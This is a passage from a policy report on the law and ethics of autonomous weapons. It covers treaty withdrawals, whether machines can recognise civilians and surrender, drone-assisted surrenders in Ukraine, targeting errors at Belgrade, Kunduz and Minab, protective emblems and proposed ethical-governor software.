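Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus and cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and other parties objected.

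The withdrawals weaken the prospects for an anti-personnel ban on autonomous weapons. The five governments wanted mines to slow soldiers crossing a land border, which is also the most plausible defensive use for a sentry gun. They had accepted the mine ban for years and gave it up when invasion seemed more likely. They would have little reason to accept a similar rule now if Russia stayed out. Many of the governments that joined the mine ban in 1997 thought mines were of limited use, whereas the military value of autonomous weapons is still growing.

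About 160 states remain in the mine ban, and its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so the withdrawals do not show that it failed. The five states that left also did so openly, through the treaty's own procedure, when they could have laid mines in secret. Timing may matter too. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before armies depended on it, and it has not had a similar wave of withdrawals. The opportunity to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons that early is shrinking, because Ukraine and Russia are already fitting drones with more and more of the necessary software.

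Supporters of a ban also have to consider that a frightened government forbidden to use autonomous guns might lay mines instead. Soldiers can switch off a gun when the war ends or when a family walks up to the fence, but long-lasting mines stay dangerous until someone clears them. This favours a strict rule on overrides for any border gun that a treaty allows. It does not help much with mobile weapons that hunt people, because a minefield cannot replace them.

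Drafters can at least decide how easily states can leave a treaty. Withdrawal from the mine ban takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the conflict ends, so Ukraine could not simply withdraw. The CCW has a similar rule with a one-year notice period, which would apply to a new protocol on autonomous weapons. A state that expected an invasion would have to give notice at least a year before the fighting began to be free of the protocol.

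## Can a weapon recognise civilians, the wounded and people who surrender?

If states do not ban autonomous weapons that target people, armies that use them will rely on software to distinguish people they may attack from people they may not. Software can already find people in video and label some of what they carry. But whether the law protects a person depends largely on facts that a camera cannot show directly, such as whether the person belongs to an army, what they intend, and whether they can still fight.

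### Who is a lawful target

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. A few soldiers in a crowd do not change the status of everyone else in it.

Civilians lose their protection under Article 51 only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause a certain kind of harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Someone who drives shells to a gun in action meets these conditions, but a baker who sells bread to the gunners does not. A farmer who fires at a patrol is a lawful target while doing so and is protected again afterwards, although a court may still punish the farmer for the shooting. Some governments think the guidance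 protects too many people.

Article 41 protects soldiers from attack as hors de combat if the enemy has captured them, if they clearly express an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. *Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019) adds that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not protected.

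| Legal question | What a camera may show | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person belong to the armed forces? | Uniform, weapon, position | Membership |
| Is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities? | Digging, driving, carrying, firing | The purpose and effect of the act, and whether it is still going on |
| Is a soldier surrendering? | Raised hands, a dropped rifle | An intention that the soldier has clearly expressed |
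| Have wounds put a soldier out of the fight? | A body lying still | Whether the soldier can still defend himself |
| Has the enemy captured this soldier? | A person walking among enemy troops | Who controls whom |

Appearance is still useful evidence in a war between two regular armies, where uniforms usually show who is a soldier. It is much less useful against an armed group that wears no uniform. A uniform also never shows whether its wearer has surrendered, because soldiers who surrender are still in uniform.

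### Hard cases on a forest trail and a staircase

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes fictional battles in which an army might use an autonomous weapon. It contains questions for government lawyers but no answers. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where all three authors work, scheduled four workshops on the scenarios for delegates at the final GGE session, according to UNODA.

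In one scenario, sensors pick up a group walking along a narrow forest trail towards the front at dusk. They are carrying "elongated objects" that nobody can identify at that distance. Enemy soldiers have been using such trails, but a few villagers live in the forest and move about at irregular times. The army may attack only people it has positively identified as enemy personnel.

The objects could be rifles, hoes or fishing rods. Better cameras might show which, but a villager may also carry a rifle to hunt or guard animals. The direction of travel is weak evidence too, since the villagers use the same trails. Given this doubt, the presumption of civilian status should prevent an attack. A patrol could move closer, call out or follow the group, although this might let soldiers get past. A weapon that attacks whenever it detects a person with a long object near the front would attack despite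 the doubt.

In another scenario, a sniper from an armed group shoots at a patrol from an apartment block and changes position between shots. One suggested task for an autonomous weapon is to stop the sniper from escaping by the stairs, the roof or the alleys, but Persi Paoli and colleagues note that residents use the same routes. A man without a rifle who comes out of the stairwell two minutes after the last shot could be the sniper, who has left the rifle upstairs, or a resident running from the shooting. He would look the same in either case. If a sensor had followed him continuously from the window to the door, the identification would be good. Otherwise, only his presence near the shooting would connect him with it.

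Recognising a particular individual may be easier than recognising a fighter. In a third scenario, the leaders of the armed group meet in a residential neighbourhood, and in the most favourable version the army has biometric data on them. Software might match a face to a named commander quite reliably. The match would not show whether the commander was surrendering, or whether the other people in the room were bodyguards or civilians.

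### What "95 per cent accurate" means

Suppose 1,000 people use a road and 50 of them are combatants. A classifier judges each person once and is right 95 per cent of the time for both combatants and civilians. It correctly flags about 48 of the 50 combatants, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 950 civilians as combatants, which is about 48 people. Half of the people it flags are therefore civilians, even though it classifies 95 per cent of people correctly.

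The result depends as much on who is on the road as on the classifier.

| Accuracy for each group | Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 50 | 91% |
| 95% | 50 | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 99% | 50 | 50 | 10 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 50 | 1 | 2% |

A commander therefore cannot work out from an accuracy figure alone how many of the people attacked would be civilians. The commander also needs an estimate of how many combatants are present, and that number can change during a single search. A weapon that made few mistakes over trenches could make many more after drifting over a village, even if its software worked equally well in both places.

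The 95 per cent in the example is an assumption, not a measurement of any real system. A human sentry with the same error rates would flag the same number of civilians, so the example does not show that machines are worse than people. It also does not show that 48 civilians would die, because the weapon may have only one warhead and an operator may review each person it flags.

The two error rates also need not be equal. An army could accept more missed combatants in return for fewer mistaken attacks. If the classifier flagged only 60 per cent of combatants but 0.5 per cent of civilians, it would flag 30 combatants and about five civilians. The presumption of civilian status supports this choice, but a commander whose convoy is about to use the road would feel some pressure to miss fewer combatants.

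A second check helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If an equally accurate and fully independent check had to confirm each flag, only two or three civilians would remain flagged, along with about 45 combatants. But two cameras may both mistake a crutch for a rifle, and then the second adds little. Repeated checks can also increase the risk of a mistaken attack. If a weapon assessed the same civilian ten times, attacked after any single match and made independent errors, that risk would be about 40 per cent. Real errors are rarely that independent, because a man on crutches might be misclassified as a rifleman every time, by every weapon that runs the same software.

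### Sparrow's argument about surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) assumes for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will often be able to tell military targets from civilian ones, and examines whether they could also recognise that a military target has surrendered. Sparrow discusses the ethics and leaves the legality of particular uses to lawyers.

One of Sparrow's two reasons for doubt, given in 2015, was that even the most sophisticated systems could not reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in natural light. That reason is much weaker now, because manufacturers sell munitions that, in flight, detect and classify people. Sparrow also argued that a weapon must recognise what people are doing as well as what they are, and this related point has held up better. For example, the weapon has to detect that a soldier has dropped a rifle, left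 cover and raised both hands.

The other reason is that surrender depends on intention and context. According to Sparrow, soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. A soldier who walks into the open with empty hands achieves all three, but the signals of surrender vary between countries and between kinds of unit.

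Some signals of surrender are also false. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, which the law forbids. If a weapon spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it appeared and start shooting again once it had gone. If it attacked people whose surrender it classified as fake, it would sometimes kill people who meant it. Suppose a squad fakes a surrender, then runs out of ammunition and raises its hands again an hour later. To attack the squad lawfully, someone would need good grounds for thinking that the second surrender was also false.

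A weapon also cannot take prisoners. Soldiers might surrender to it knowing that nobody will come for them, and Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Armies might then suspect every surrender to a machine, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous.

Sparrow distinguishes three standards for how well a weapon must recognise protected people: as well as soldiers actually do in war, as well as soldiers would if they made every reasonable effort, and almost perfectly. People who judge the rules of war by their results should accept a weapon that meets the first standard, because using it would then save lives. People who think an attacker owes something to each surrendering individual will want at least the second. Sparrow does not choose between the standards, but expects even the lowest to be difficult to meet in some settings for years.

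### Would referral to a person or a narrower task solve the problem?

One remedy is to make the weapon ask a person before it attacks. Sparrow objects that if it asks only in doubtful cases, it will not ask when it has wrongly classified a soldier as still fighting. He also objects that if it asks every time, it is no longer autonomous and cannot attack when the enemy jams the link or events move too fast for the operator. The first objection is a good one. The second mainly concerns military usefulness, so it does not count against asking every time as a way to protect people who surrender.

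Sparrow also considers limiting what the weapon may attack. It could fire only at troops who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting when it came near, which is lawful, and could move around unharmed. Even so, the pause in shooting might greatly help the soldiers they had been firing at. The engineer John Canning proposed attacking weapons instead of people, and imagined machines that would cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow replies that any force strong enough to disable a tank's gun may kill the crew. Agreed electronic signals for surrender would help regular armies, but insurgents are unlikely to carry the transmitters, and soldiers who lost theirs might have no way to surrender.

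Sparrow thinks the most promising remedy is to use the weapons only in kinds of warfare where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. Air combat has no widely agreed way to surrender. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry in a town or a jungle. This remedy fits well with the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, though Sparrow reaches it by different reasoning.

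Sparrow distinguishes between a "tight leash" and a "long leash" for weapons that cannot recognise surrender. A torpedo, which may travel for up to forty minutes, is on a tight leash. If the target ship surrenders during that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime, because the submarine's crew checked the ship before they fired. An underwater drone that hunts any warship across a wide area for months is on a long leash, because no person has checked the particular ship it hits.

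Sparrow sees two objections to the long leash. A low overall risk of hitting someone who has surrendered may not satisfy the duty of care towards the particular person in danger. Launching such a weapon may also breach the "no quarter" rule if that rule requires an army to preserve the opportunity to surrender, rather than only forbidding the army to deny it on purpose. Sparrow remains "conflicted" about using weapons in this way.

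### What a reasonable commander would have recognised

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the law is less demanding than Sparrow's three intentions suggest, because a weapon would only have to recognise clear signals. Article 41 protects people whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such, and it requires a surrender to be clear. A soldier who has privately decided to give up but is still crouching behind a wall with a rifle is not yet protected.

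Courts have used a similar standard for civilians. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The tribunal asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the victim was a combatant. *Out of the loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) describes the law of armed conflict as a balance between fighting effectively and minimising harm. A rule that treated every honest mistake as a violation would upset that balance.

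The standard is harder to apply when nobody is watching. Suppose a commander launches a munition at soldiers in a wood, and half an hour later it kills one who is standing in a clearing with raised hands, where the commander cannot see him. As with a weapon that may lose its link, it makes more sense to ask what a reasonable commander would have expected at launch than what this commander saw. Otherwise an army could avoid the duty by using weapons that send back no pictures. If the soldiers were surrounded and had been giving up all week, a reasonable commander would have foreseen that someone might try to surrender, and would not have sent a weapon that could not respond to a surrender.

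Human soldiers also miss surrenders, and some ignore them. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, therefore compares autonomous weapons with soldiers instead of with perfection. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accepts that the weapons have "very real limitations" but presents them as a step towards less brutal warfare. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest a comparison that legal advisers could use. They ask whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same purpose. The alternative to a munition that searches a wood may be a drone with a pilot, who can see raised hands, or an artillery barrage, which nobody can surrender to.

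### Surrenders to drones in Ukraine

On 9 May 2023 a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, surrendered to a Ukrainian drone in a trench near Bakhmut. He threw his rifle aside and raised his crossed arms with an armed quadcopter above him. Fakty's *We are like hamsters in a maze* (2023) gives his account and that of Yuriy Fedorenko, the commander of the drone unit, who said Anitin was 30 seconds from death.

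The operators sent the armed drone to another target. They wrote a note with the word "Surrender" and an instruction to follow the drone, weighted it with earth and dropped it beside Anitin. He gestured that he agreed but kept trying to ask whether they would kill him. An operator answered by shaking the drone from side to side. As Anitin followed the drone, other Russian soldiers opened fire on him, and the Ukrainians attacked those soldiers with drones and artillery. Ukrainian soldiers checked that he was not carrying explosives before they took him prisoner.

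| What the Ukrainians did | What a machine would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Noticed the discarded rifle and the crossed arms | Recognise an improvised gesture |
| Sent the armed drone away | Judge that the surrender was probably genuine |
| Dropped a note and answered a question with the drone's movements | Communicate with someone who had no working radio link to it |
| Protected him from the Russians who fired on him | Tell one Russian soldier from others in the same uniform |
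| Checked him for explosives and took him prisoner | Hand over to people on the ground |

The pilot's feelings mattered too. He told The Wall Street Journal that he felt sorry for Anitin after watching him plead, according to *Ukrainians were 'ready to eliminate' Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says*, by McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych. The law does not require pity, and another pilot might have felt anger. McCluskey and colleagues also warn that CNN saw only an edited video and could not verify whether the prisoner spoke under duress.

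DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt, its processing and its completion. Article 41 protects a soldier from the moment of a clear attempt, so a machine could at first comply by not attacking. In Bakhmut, everything after the first two steps went beyond that minimum. But without the later steps, Anitin would probably have stayed in the trench, where the next drone might not have detected that he had surrendered.

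The case of his two companions shows how hard it is to recognise the wounded. Both were seriously injured, and Anitin said one could not move, but both still had weapons. A man who cannot walk may be defenceless, or he may be able to throw a grenade at whoever approaches. Someone watching from above would have to judge which from small movements. Neither account includes what the operators knew about the injuries while they were attacking the trench.

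Anitin and the operators improvised, but an organised procedure for surrendering to drones already existed. Under a Ukrainian scheme called "I Want to Live", Russian soldiers could send a text message to arrange a time, wait for a drone and follow it with their hands in the air, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*. This removes much of the ambiguity, because the operators know in advance that someone wants to give up. The figure in Khomenko's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* comes from Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and covers the winter of 2026. In one case, two soldiers surrendered after a drone broadcast a warning, then persuaded three others hiding nearby to do the same. The minister's figure does not give a success rate, because it leaves out soldiers who tried to surrender and failed.

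Ground robots have taken prisoners as well. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a position in the Kharkiv region using only uncrewed machines. Espreso's *3rd Assault Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* reports that flying drones and explosive ground robots attacked first, and that the Russians announced their surrender as another robot approached their ruined dugout. They surrendered because they feared the next robot would blow them up, but once they did, the robot had to refrain from attacking.

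In January 2026 a machine-gun robot, the Droid TW-7.62, captured three soldiers near Lyman. The manufacturer's video shows them approaching one at a time, taking off their gear and lying down. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Force Four Russian Soldiers to Surrender Without a Single Shot* reports that the robot guided the prisoners "under remote control", although Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) called it autonomous. The episode therefore shows that soldiers will surrender to a machine, but not that the machine recognised their surrender.

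President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that, for the first time in the war, uncrewed systems had taken an enemy position and its occupants had surrendered. He did not identify the operation. 404 Media suggested one from December 2025, but The Wall Street Journal's report of that attack mentioned no surrender, and the Ukrainian troops who later entered the position found bodies. The July 2025 operation matches his description better, although it took place nine months before he spoke.

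### From recognising people to recognising surrender

The surrenders in Ukraine cannot be used to estimate a machine's error rate, because human operators were in control in the cases described in enough detail to tell. Software increasingly helps these operators detect people. The maker of the Droid has added a system that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to help operators detect enemy personnel at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Detecting a person is a different task from recognising that the person is surrendering, so a low error rate for detection would be little evidence that a system can recognise surrender.

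Test results may also not carry over to new conditions. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, following the original method as closely as they could. The models they tried scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. Today's models are much better, but images of smoke, fog or an enemy trying to hide differ from a test set far more than the new photographs differed from the originals. An error rate for recognising surrender would be useful only if the testers said which signals they used, at what distance and in what weather, and reported missed surrenders separately from cases where the system wrongly detected one.

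When few soldiers are surrendering, most of the surrenders a weapon detects can be false, even if it is usually right. Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 soldiers, of whom ten are trying to surrender, and it classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It recognises nine or ten of the surrenders but also wrongly classifies about 50 of the other 990 soldiers as surrendering, so more than four-fifths of the surrenders it detects are false. An army that saw those figures might adjust the weapon to respond only to the most obvious signals, and would then kill more of the ten, although Article 41 protects each of them however few they are.

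One UNIDIR scenario applies this to a place where autonomous weapons might seem easiest to justify. An army is about to attack trenches in the mountains, hours from the nearest village. Fog limits visibility to a few hundred metres and blurs the sensors. With no civilians present, a weapon that attacked everyone in the trenches would hit only soldiers. But in one variant, the trenches may also contain a small medical post, with wounded men among the troops.

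Suppose 300 soldiers hold the position, and 20 are too badly wounded to fight. The weapon could correctly identify all 300 as enemy soldiers and still attack the 20 wounded, whom the law protects. An infantry squad might make some of the same mistakes in the fog, but its members could hear someone call out, see a bandage when they got close, and stop shooting once nobody shot back.

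## Can protected people and places be marked or listed so that weapons avoid them?

A weapon that can't tell a wounded soldier from a fighting one may still be able to avoid a hospital if it stores the hospital's coordinates, or a lorry if it can detect the red cross on its roof. Armies have long used lists and signs this way, and some roboticists want to add software that refuses to attack anything protected. All three methods depend on people getting the facts right beforehand, and in three American strikes since 1999 people got them wrong in different ways.

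### How American no-strike lists work

A no-strike list records places that a force must not attack. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the US military's Joint Staff, makes each regional command responsible for the list in its area. The most sensitive category includes embassies, places of worship, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, prisons and dams. Homes, markets, power stations and food stores are in a less sensitive category.

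Staff can start a list by searching the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), a central intelligence database, for the codes that mark these kinds of facilities. They then check the results, add places that aid groups and other agencies report, and compare the list with the target list. They may also add a place before anyone has verified it, which the instruction calls prudent if the place is at risk.

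Listing a place does not protect it permanently. If an enemy stores weapons in a school, the command can add a second, "hostile" code to the school's record, which permits an attack while the code is in effect. A school inside a military base keeps its protection unless someone confirms that it serves a military purpose, and analysts are supposed to record it as a separate facility.

The instruction also says that images used to estimate civilian harm should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a commander waives the rule. But according to a footnote, this does not set a schedule for updating the database. Analysts could therefore study last week's photograph of a building and still rely on a ten-year-old record of what it is.

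### The embassy in Belgrade and the hospital in Kunduz

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, a few hundred metres away. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to work out the headquarters' position from its street address. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, and reviewers caught neither error. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

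On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and they were on the no-strike list. According to the findings of the American investigation, which the military published in 2016, the crew had taken off early without the list, and their communications equipment then failed, so they could not receive updates. They were looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized, but the coordinates they had for it led to an open field, so they picked a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description.

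About a minute before firing, the gunship's crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry. MSF telephoned American forces about twelve minutes into the attack, but the gunship had stopped firing by the time the headquarters staff understood what was happening.

### The school in Minab

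The war with Iran appears to provide a third case. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab on 28 February 2026. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence was put up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite pictures showed a sports field, three public entrances and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless passed the school's details to Central Command, which ran the war, with a code that labelled the building a military target.

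CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report of what American officials told the press, says that an intelligence analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. Some Central Command staff also relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

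None of this comes from a published official finding. Reuters reported in March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. However, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quoted a Pentagon official as saying in July that the investigation was continuing. President Trump had said in June, "I don't think it was us." In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The evidence for outdated data is still fairly strong, because several news organisations heard similar accounts from officials and the satellite pictures support them.

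If the accounts are right, the way Americans compile no-strike lists helps to explain the error. A search for school codes would miss a school labeled in the database as part of a base, so the school would be left off the no-strike list. The same wrong label could also make it a target, and comparing the two lists would not reveal a conflict because the building would appear only on the target list.

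Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Even so, the 2015 instruction would have required planners to presume the school was protected and to weigh the harm to the children against the military advantage of attacking the base.

### Would an autonomous weapon use a list better?

People chose or approved the target in all three strikes. An autonomous weapon could carry the list as a map of areas it must not attack and check every target's position against it. That check would probably have prevented the Kunduz attack, because a computer can easily compare two sets of coordinates, which staff under pressure failed to do. But the weapon would need a current list on board before launch. A munition launched in a hurry with a broken data link would lack one, as the gunship's crew did.

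The same check would not have saved the embassy or the school, but software might have helped by comparing the database with outside information. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that some targeting experts want software to check the database automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. Such a comparison might well have flagged the Minab school, judging by the title of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, but it would be less likely to find a village clinic with no website.

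Warnings also work only if people act on them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN story in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting platform had carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, draws a similar lesson and discusses Minab alongside Kunduz and a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021. An autonomous weapon could at least be programmed not to attack anything whose record was more than a year old. Commanders at the start of a war would be tempted to switch that rule off, since it could rule out thousands of targets at once.

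Even a well-kept list goes out of date. Suppose a city has 500 protected buildings, and each year ten of them are new or have moved. After five years without updates, the list will lack about 50 buildings that need protection, often temporary clinics and shelters set up because of the war. The list also suits buildings much better than people. The 2015 instruction's procedures for generating lists automatically cover entities with geographic coordinates, and a medic moving across a field has no fixed coordinates to enter.

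A no-strike list protects a hospital only from attackers who want to avoid it, and sharing the list can reveal the hospital's location to others. During the war in Syria, aid organisations gave the UN the locations of hospitals so that it could pass them to Russia and other parties. Some of these hospitals were bombed anyway. A UN board of inquiry concluded in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably carried out several of the attacks it examined.

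### The red cross, red crescent and red crystal

A sign moves with whoever or whatever carries it, so it can protect a medic or an ambulance as well as a building. The Geneva Conventions recognise the red cross and the red crescent, and a 2005 protocol added the red crystal, a red diamond-shaped frame for those who want to use neither. When used for protection, these emblems show an attacker that a person, vehicle or building is medical. They also have an "indicative" use, as on a fundraiser's jacket, which shows only a link to the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement.

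The law protects an ambulance whether or not it displays a red cross, and it lets commanders hide the emblem if showing it would give away a position. Some Ukrainian medics have said that they removed their emblems because Russian forces aimed at them. A weapon that avoided only marked vehicles would therefore fail to avoid many of the ambulances it should.

Thermal cameras can also miss emblems that people see easily, because red and white paint at the same temperature can look almost alike to them. An annex to Additional Protocol I recommends a black undercoat for the red, so that infrared instruments can pick out the shape. It also provides for flashing blue lights, radio signals and radar transponders, mostly for medical aircraft and ships. Such signals suit autonomous weapons better than paint, because a receiver can detect a transponder at night or through cloud. But a small field hospital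 may not have a transponder, and jamming can block the signal.

The American investigation of the attack on the MSF hospital in Kunduz found that the crew could not readily see any internationally recognised medical sign in the dark. MSF had put its own flags on the roof and kept the lights on, but its logo is not one of the recognised emblems. Treaties provide a blue shield for cultural property and three orange circles for dams and nuclear power stations, but no widely used sign for ordinary schools. The building in Minab was full of children, and no sign in common use would have let a missile's camera identify it as a school.

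### The digital emblem

The ICRC is leading a project to create a digital version of the emblems, mainly to protect computers. A hacker inside a hospital's network sees no red cross and might shut down the machines that run an intensive care unit without knowing what they do. The ICRC wants a standard signal that makes such systems "more visibly and reliably protected" from cyber operations.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the signal. Ermert, in *DIEM*, reports that the work was initially postponed at a meeting in Dublin because participants disagreed about how many kinds of organisation should be able to use the emblem. The working group's charter, in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, now covers the blue shield as well as the three medical emblems, and notes that other laws and agreements can also establish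 emblems. The group is not inventing emblems that have no physical counterpart.

The group had planned to finish its list of requirements in November 2025, but it was still a draft in June 2026. That draft, *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026), describes the emblem as a way for "an asset" to signal that it should be protected. An earlier IETF draft referred to "digital assets", so the newer wording leaves more room for marking physical things. The technical architecture comes after the requirements. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, opened two related studies in December 2025, and its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* is due in January 2028. The ICRC launched the second phase of the project in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026).

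The emblem is thus years away from general use, and at first it would do little to stop a drone, because a munition's camera cannot detect a signal on a hospital's server. A later version might let a hospital or ambulance broadcast a signed message that weapons could receive. One proposal before the IETF aims to let military units identify protected assets, though it concentrates on network-connected infrastructure. Governments would then have to agree that their weapons must check for the message, which none of the technical groups can decide for them.

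Felix Linker and David Basin, who designed that proposal, want attackers to be able to check for an emblem without revealing themselves. An attacker that had to ask a hospital's computer for its emblem would reveal an interest in the hospital, and might prefer not to ask.

The Human Flag Association, a private group, has proposed a symbol for people who surrender. The group says the symbol is part of an open protocol, HF SIGNAL 01, intended to help autonomous and semi-autonomous systems recognise surrender. The association's founder argues in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) that some safeguards in military AI are ways of complying with existing law rather than optional extras. This is a reasonable argument for making weapons respond to surrender, but a weaker one for adopting a particular symbol. The red cross works because nearly every government has promised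 to respect it and armies teach it to recruits. No treaty gives the new symbol that status, and a soldier who has never seen it, or has lost the cloth it is printed on, would still have to raise his hands.

### Software that withholds fire

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might one day obey the law better than soldiers do. He proposed an "ethical governor" that would check each attack before a machine carried it out. The governor would store prohibitions drawn from the law of war and obligations drawn from the mission's orders. It would allow an attack only if no prohibition applied and the orders called for it, and would then look for the weapon and aim point that did the least harm to civilians. An operator could overrule it, but would have to take responsibility for doing so.

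In 2009, Arkin and his colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described computer simulations of the governor. In one, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked an attack because the rules protected cemeteries. This resembled a real case in Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces chose not to attack people they believed were Taliban fighters at a funeral. In another simulation, the governor permitted an attack on an enemy convoy after selecting an option that limited the damage nearby.

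The simulations showed that software could apply such rules consistently. They did not test whether it could identify places and people, because its input already labeled the place as a cemetery and the people as fighters. If someone had entered the Minab school as a missile base, none of the governor's prohibitions would have applied to attacking it. Arkin replies to doubts about recognition that a machine does not have to protect its own life, so it can wait or move closer before it fires.

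In 2018, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a "minimally just" AI that would refuse only attacks that are clearly wrong, such as those on a red cross, on a person who is surrendering or on obvious civilians. This is more modest than a system like Arkin's, which they called "maximally just" because it has to work out which attacks are right. A person would still choose the target in the usual way. Software in the weapon would make a last check, and could call off the attack if the camera picked up a protected sign that the planners had missed. Scholz later led an Australian research centre that supported the development of software for identifying protected objects and people. The case for the idea still rests mostly on argument, and published error rates from realistic combat conditions would make it much stronger.

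Two error rates matter: how often software misses a real protective sign, and how often it detects one that isn't there. Suppose an air force makes 10,000 attacks, ten of them mistakenly aimed at marked hospitals or ambulances. Software that recognises the sign in 80 per cent of cases would stop eight of the ten. If it also detected a red cross that wasn't there in 1 per cent of the other attacks, it would call off about 100 lawful ones, or more than twelve for each mistake it prevented. At 0.1 per cent, it would call off about ten lawful attacks, which an air force might well accept to avoid bombing eight hospitals or ambulances.

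Software that stops a weapon from striking a protected person or place has to act early enough for the weapon to land somewhere safer, just as an operator's abort command does. It also protects nobody if the army switches it off or an intruder alters it.

### What if the enemy uses false signs?

If weapons reliably avoid red crosses, an army could easily protect an ammunition lorry by painting one on it. Article 38 of Additional Protocol I forbids such misuse of the emblem. Misuse becomes perfidy under Article 37 if someone invites an enemy to trust in the law's protection, intending to betray that trust, and kills, injures or captures people by doing so. Soldiers who drive up to a checkpoint in a marked ambulance and shoot the guards commit perfidy. A driver who uses a red cross only to get his shells through breaks the law but probably does not commit perfidy.

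Both states and armed groups misuse protective emblems. In July 2008 Colombian soldiers posed as aid workers to rescue fifteen hostages from the FARC guerrillas, and one of them wore a Red Cross emblem. President Álvaro Uribe apologised and said that the soldier had acted out of nerves. The ICRC protested after a video suggested that the soldier had put the emblem on before the operation began. The rescue saved lives, but it gave guerrillas a reason to distrust people who later approached them wearing a red cross.

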